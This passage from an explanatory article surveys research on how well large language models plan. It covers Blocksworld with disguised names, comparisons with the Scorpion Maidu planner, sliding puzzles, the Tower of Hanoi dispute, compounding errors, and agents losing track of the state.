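| Fast Downward, a conventional planner | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 solved 210 problems when they used ordinary names, but only one when those names were replaced with unrelated words. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back, GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the problems. A model that understood the rules and was confused only by the vocabulary should have done much better.

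Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, within a week of its release in September 2024, and did not call it an approximate retriever, as they had earlier models. But it solved only 24 per cent of 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. When the researchers made the goal impossible, it identified the problem as impossible in 27 per cent of cases and wrote a full plan anyway in 54 per cent. It also cost about $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward solved each one in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), described reasoning models as "significantly better" but "still fallible" generators of plans for an outside program to check.

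### Language models against planning programs

Progress over the next two years disproved the claim that models cannot plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and they added newer models when they revised the paper in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen them in training. Some tasks were far larger than those in the earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks. The models had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a validator checked every plan.

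Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. When all names were replaced with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and the open model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 to 93.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, random names | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
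|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | yes |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | no |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | yes |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | no |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | no |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | yes |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | no |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | yes |

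The last column comes from the model's written reasoning. Given a grid, a mover and some objects that can be pushed, Gemini often worked out that it was looking at Sokoban, although every word had changed. Memory may therefore still explain some of its success on disguised tasks, but recognition can't explain most of the score. Gemini never recognised four of the domains, and the disguise lowered its total there only from 141 to 134. In the four it did recognise, the total also fell by seven, from 104 to 97.

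The comparison with Scorpion Maidu depends on computing resources and on the domain. Each planning program had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory on a single processor core, and the tasks it solved typically took it only seconds. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. The overall totals also hide large differences between domains. In Rovers, for example, Gemini solved about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

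### Why names still matter

The remaining drop could mean that models plan partly by association, or that strange words are harder to keep track of. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually changed the names in Blocksworld. As the share of renamed facts rose from none to all, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent. The shortest plans stayed the same, so the problems were no harder in principle. The model never declined to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions did not hold.

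A test of OpenAI's o4-mini suggests that much of the difficulty lies in understanding the problem. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that the model solved 60 per cent of the tasks in one domain with disguised names, and 98 per cent after the researchers asked it to translate the names back into sensible ones. GPT-4 had gained little even when the prompt supplied the translation. The two models faced different domains and disguises, but the results suggest that o4-mini, unlike GPT-4, could plan well once it knew what the names meant.

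Recent models still differ widely in how well they plan. The later version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes models from 2026. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97 per cent of its Mystery Blocksworld problems, and GPT-5.4 solved only 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 also solved fewer than half of the ordinary logistics problems, so unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty. These figures are less reliable than those of Corrêa and colleagues, because another language model graded the plans by comparing them with a reference solution. When that model graded the same answers three times, GPT-5.4's scores varied by up to 12 percentage points.

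### Long plans from short rules

Corrêa and colleagues found several valid plans of more than 200 steps, including one of 1,729 steps that GPT-5 wrote for the lift domain. A rule that barely looks ahead can produce a long plan, so the length of these plans doesn't show that the model looked hundreds of steps ahead.

In Blocksworld, one such rule is to move clear blocks (those with nothing on top) to the table until no block stands on another, then build the goal stacks from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to put it down, so a problem with n blocks needs at most 4n actions. For 477 blocks that is up to 1,908 actions, but the solver never has to consider more than the next block. Gemini 3.1 Pro often adopted this method in its written reasoning.

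A similar rule for the lift domain is to fetch and deliver one passenger at a time. At four actions per passenger, the largest tasks, with 470 passengers, would take at most 1,880 actions. GPT-5's longest plan could well follow this rule, although Corrêa and colleagues don't describe how it found the plan. The only foresight needed is knowing that the rule always works, which a model may have learned from its training text.

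Rules like these are less useful when an early mistake can't be undone, as can happen in Sokoban. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Irreversible mistakes alone don't explain where Gemini was weak, however, because it did just as badly in the Rovers domain.

Requiring the shortest plan is another way to make simple rules insufficient. Putting every block on the table wastes moves whenever part of a stack is already right, and a solver can avoid the waste only by comparing alternatives. In Blocksworld, a fast method can find nearly shortest plans, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest.

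Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested much newer models in October 2026. Each puzzle was a four-by-four board of numbered tiles with one gap, sometimes with fixed obstacles. The models had to give the shortest full solution in one response, without tools or feedback. The shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves, and each model made 960 attempts.

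| Model | Valid plans that reached the goal | Shortest plans | Average extra moves in successful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

(The two weakest models appear more economical than the two above them partly because they mostly succeeded on the shorter puzzles.)

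The strongest models never made an illegal move or missed the goal, but they used more unnecessary moves as the puzzles got longer. On average, the shortest plan was 82% as long as Astra's for puzzles that need 30 moves and 63% as long for those that need 40, where Astra's typical plan took more than 60. In a separate set of puzzles with obstacles that needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra still solved every puzzle but used an average of 71 more moves than necessary.

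The extra moves are more revealing because Cheng and Ling used only boards that can be solved by moving a tile one cell closer to its goal at every step, so that they could be certain of the shortest length. Solving these boards never requires moving a tile away from its place and back, which is often the hard part of a sliding puzzle. The models missed these direct routes most of the time. They may have followed a reliable method such as finishing one row before the next, but Cheng and Ling did not analyse the moves for this. A wasteful plan also doesn't show that a model looked only one move ahead, since a solver could look ten moves ahead and still miss a shortest route of forty moves.

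### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long plans concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with a simple rule. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

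*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this and three other puzzles. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, around eight disks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

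*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. Its clearest point concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The Apple team included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them.

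Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their Hanoi answers short because the lists were too long. This is less convincing at eight disks, where accuracy collapsed. He estimates ten tokens per move, so the full list takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the real limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. In a small trial, he asked several models to solve 15 disks by writing a program instead of listing the moves, and nearly all the programs worked. This shows that the models knew the method, but the program is a textbook exercise, and a model that can recall it may still be unable to carry out all 32,767 moves.

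In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole explanation. On River Crossing, however, the collapse disappeared when they used only solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can require 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work.

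So the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a plan is to find. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Hanoi mainly tests whether a model can follow a known rule for hundreds of steps without a mistake. That would also explain why giving models the method didn't help, since a model that already knows a method gains nothing from reading it again. The failures were real, but they had more to do with execution than foresight, and they come from models from the first half of 2025.

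### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and every step must be right, a plan of T steps succeeds with probability p^T. LeCun uses this kind of calculation to argue that errors accumulate in long outputs.

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at which success falls to one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
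| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

If a model makes errors a tenth as often, for example by going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability at each step, its feasible plans become about ten times longer. The formula therefore does not set a fixed limit on what language models can do. It also shows how reliable they have become. At 99 per cent reliability per step, GPT-5 would have produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps about three times in 100 million attempts.

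The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never corrected. If errors are concentrated in a few tasks, the formula can underestimate how often a model succeeds. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of 100 steps each, misunderstands the rules of one task and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no errors in the others. It is right on 99 per cent of steps and completes 99 per cent of tasks, while the formula gives a completion rate of only 37 per cent.

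The ability to correct errors changes the result even more. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) analyses a process that goes wrong with probability ε at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability c at each step. After many steps, the share of runs in the right state settles at c/(c + ε), where as many runs recover as go wrong. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.5, that share is about 98 per cent, however long the task is. A model can recover if it drafts and checks its plan before answering, and an agent can recover if it sees the result of each action. If the first illegal action ends the attempt, c is zero and the simple formula applies again.

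Assuming a constant error rate per step can also overestimate success on long plans. o1-preview solved 98 per cent of the small Blocksworld problems, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 steps, but only 24 per cent of the larger ones, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40. The formula would predict 64 per cent on the larger ones even if every small problem took 2 steps and every large one took 40, the lengths that give the steepest predicted fall. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first Hanoi mistake around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. Steps seem to become less reliable as the whole problem grows, possibly because there is more to keep track of.

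### Losing track of the state

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested this with agents that keep a written record of the current state. At each step, the model reads the record and chooses an action in one call, then updates the record from the result in a second. In a third call, it comments on the action but cannot change it. In three small simulated worlds, agents had to move objects between containers, find a way through locked doors, or run software tools that need each other's outputs. The simulator stores the true state, so the researchers could compare it with the agent's record after every action.

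The experiments varied how many things the agent had to track (the state size) and how many conditions each action depended on. In the object-moving world, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with 20 or more. In a finer search, its success rate dropped sharply at about 14.

Accumulating errors can look like a sudden decline in success as the number of objects grows. Song and Cai argue that they would produce a gradual one, so a sudden decline points to a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. But over the 40 steps they used, an error rate of 1 per cent per step leaves a 67 per cent chance of success, 5 per cent leaves 13 per cent, and 10 per cent leaves between 1 and 2 per cent. If tracking more objects raises the error rate even moderately, success will fall steeply even if the agent has no fixed limit.

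Their evidence about what fails first is more useful. They examined 447 failed runs near the point of collapse and noted when the record's accuracy, averaged over a few steps, dropped below one half, and when the agent first tried an invalid action. The record failed first in 71 to 78 per cent of runs, depending on the world and the model, typically two steps before the invalid action. The two happened at the same step in 22 to 26 per cent of runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3 per cent. On average, the record was still 79 to 88 per cent correct three steps before the invalid action, but 37 to 46 per cent correct by the time of the action.

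Since the agent chooses its actions by reading the record, a wrong record is a likely cause of a wrong action. The researchers did not confirm this, which would require correcting the record partway through and checking whether the agent recovers. Even when the record is wrong, the model's hidden states may contain the correct information, because probes of fine-tuned planners have found information there that the output did not reflect.

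The models in this study were small or old. The failure-order results come from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and the search for the critical size added only GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B. The paper says stronger models collapse later, but GPT-4o-mini collapsed at a state size of about 19 and the larger GPT-4o at about 16. The researchers chose the object-moving world for their main experiments because it showed large drops in a pilot test, so the results may exaggerate how sudden the collapse usually is, though the order of failure was similar in all three worlds.

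An agent that can check the current state doesn't have to rely on its own record of it, but it may not check. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four older models on planning tasks in two forms. The model either wrote a complete plan or acted step by step, in which case it could ask for the current state at any time but one illegal action ended the attempt. Acting step by step can't be harder, because an agent could write its plan first and then carry it out. Yet the best success rate on solvable tasks was 78 per cent with complete plans and 40 per cent when acting step by step. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failures were actions whose preconditions did not hold.

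Another remedy is to give the model less to track. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained small transformers from scratch and stored the unfinished work in an outside memory, so that the model received only one instruction at a time. For the Tower of Hanoi, each instruction is to move either one disk or a whole stack. When the instruction is to move a stack, the model breaks it into three smaller instructions and adds them to the memory. The system solved puzzles with up to 20 disks, the largest of which takes more than a million moves.
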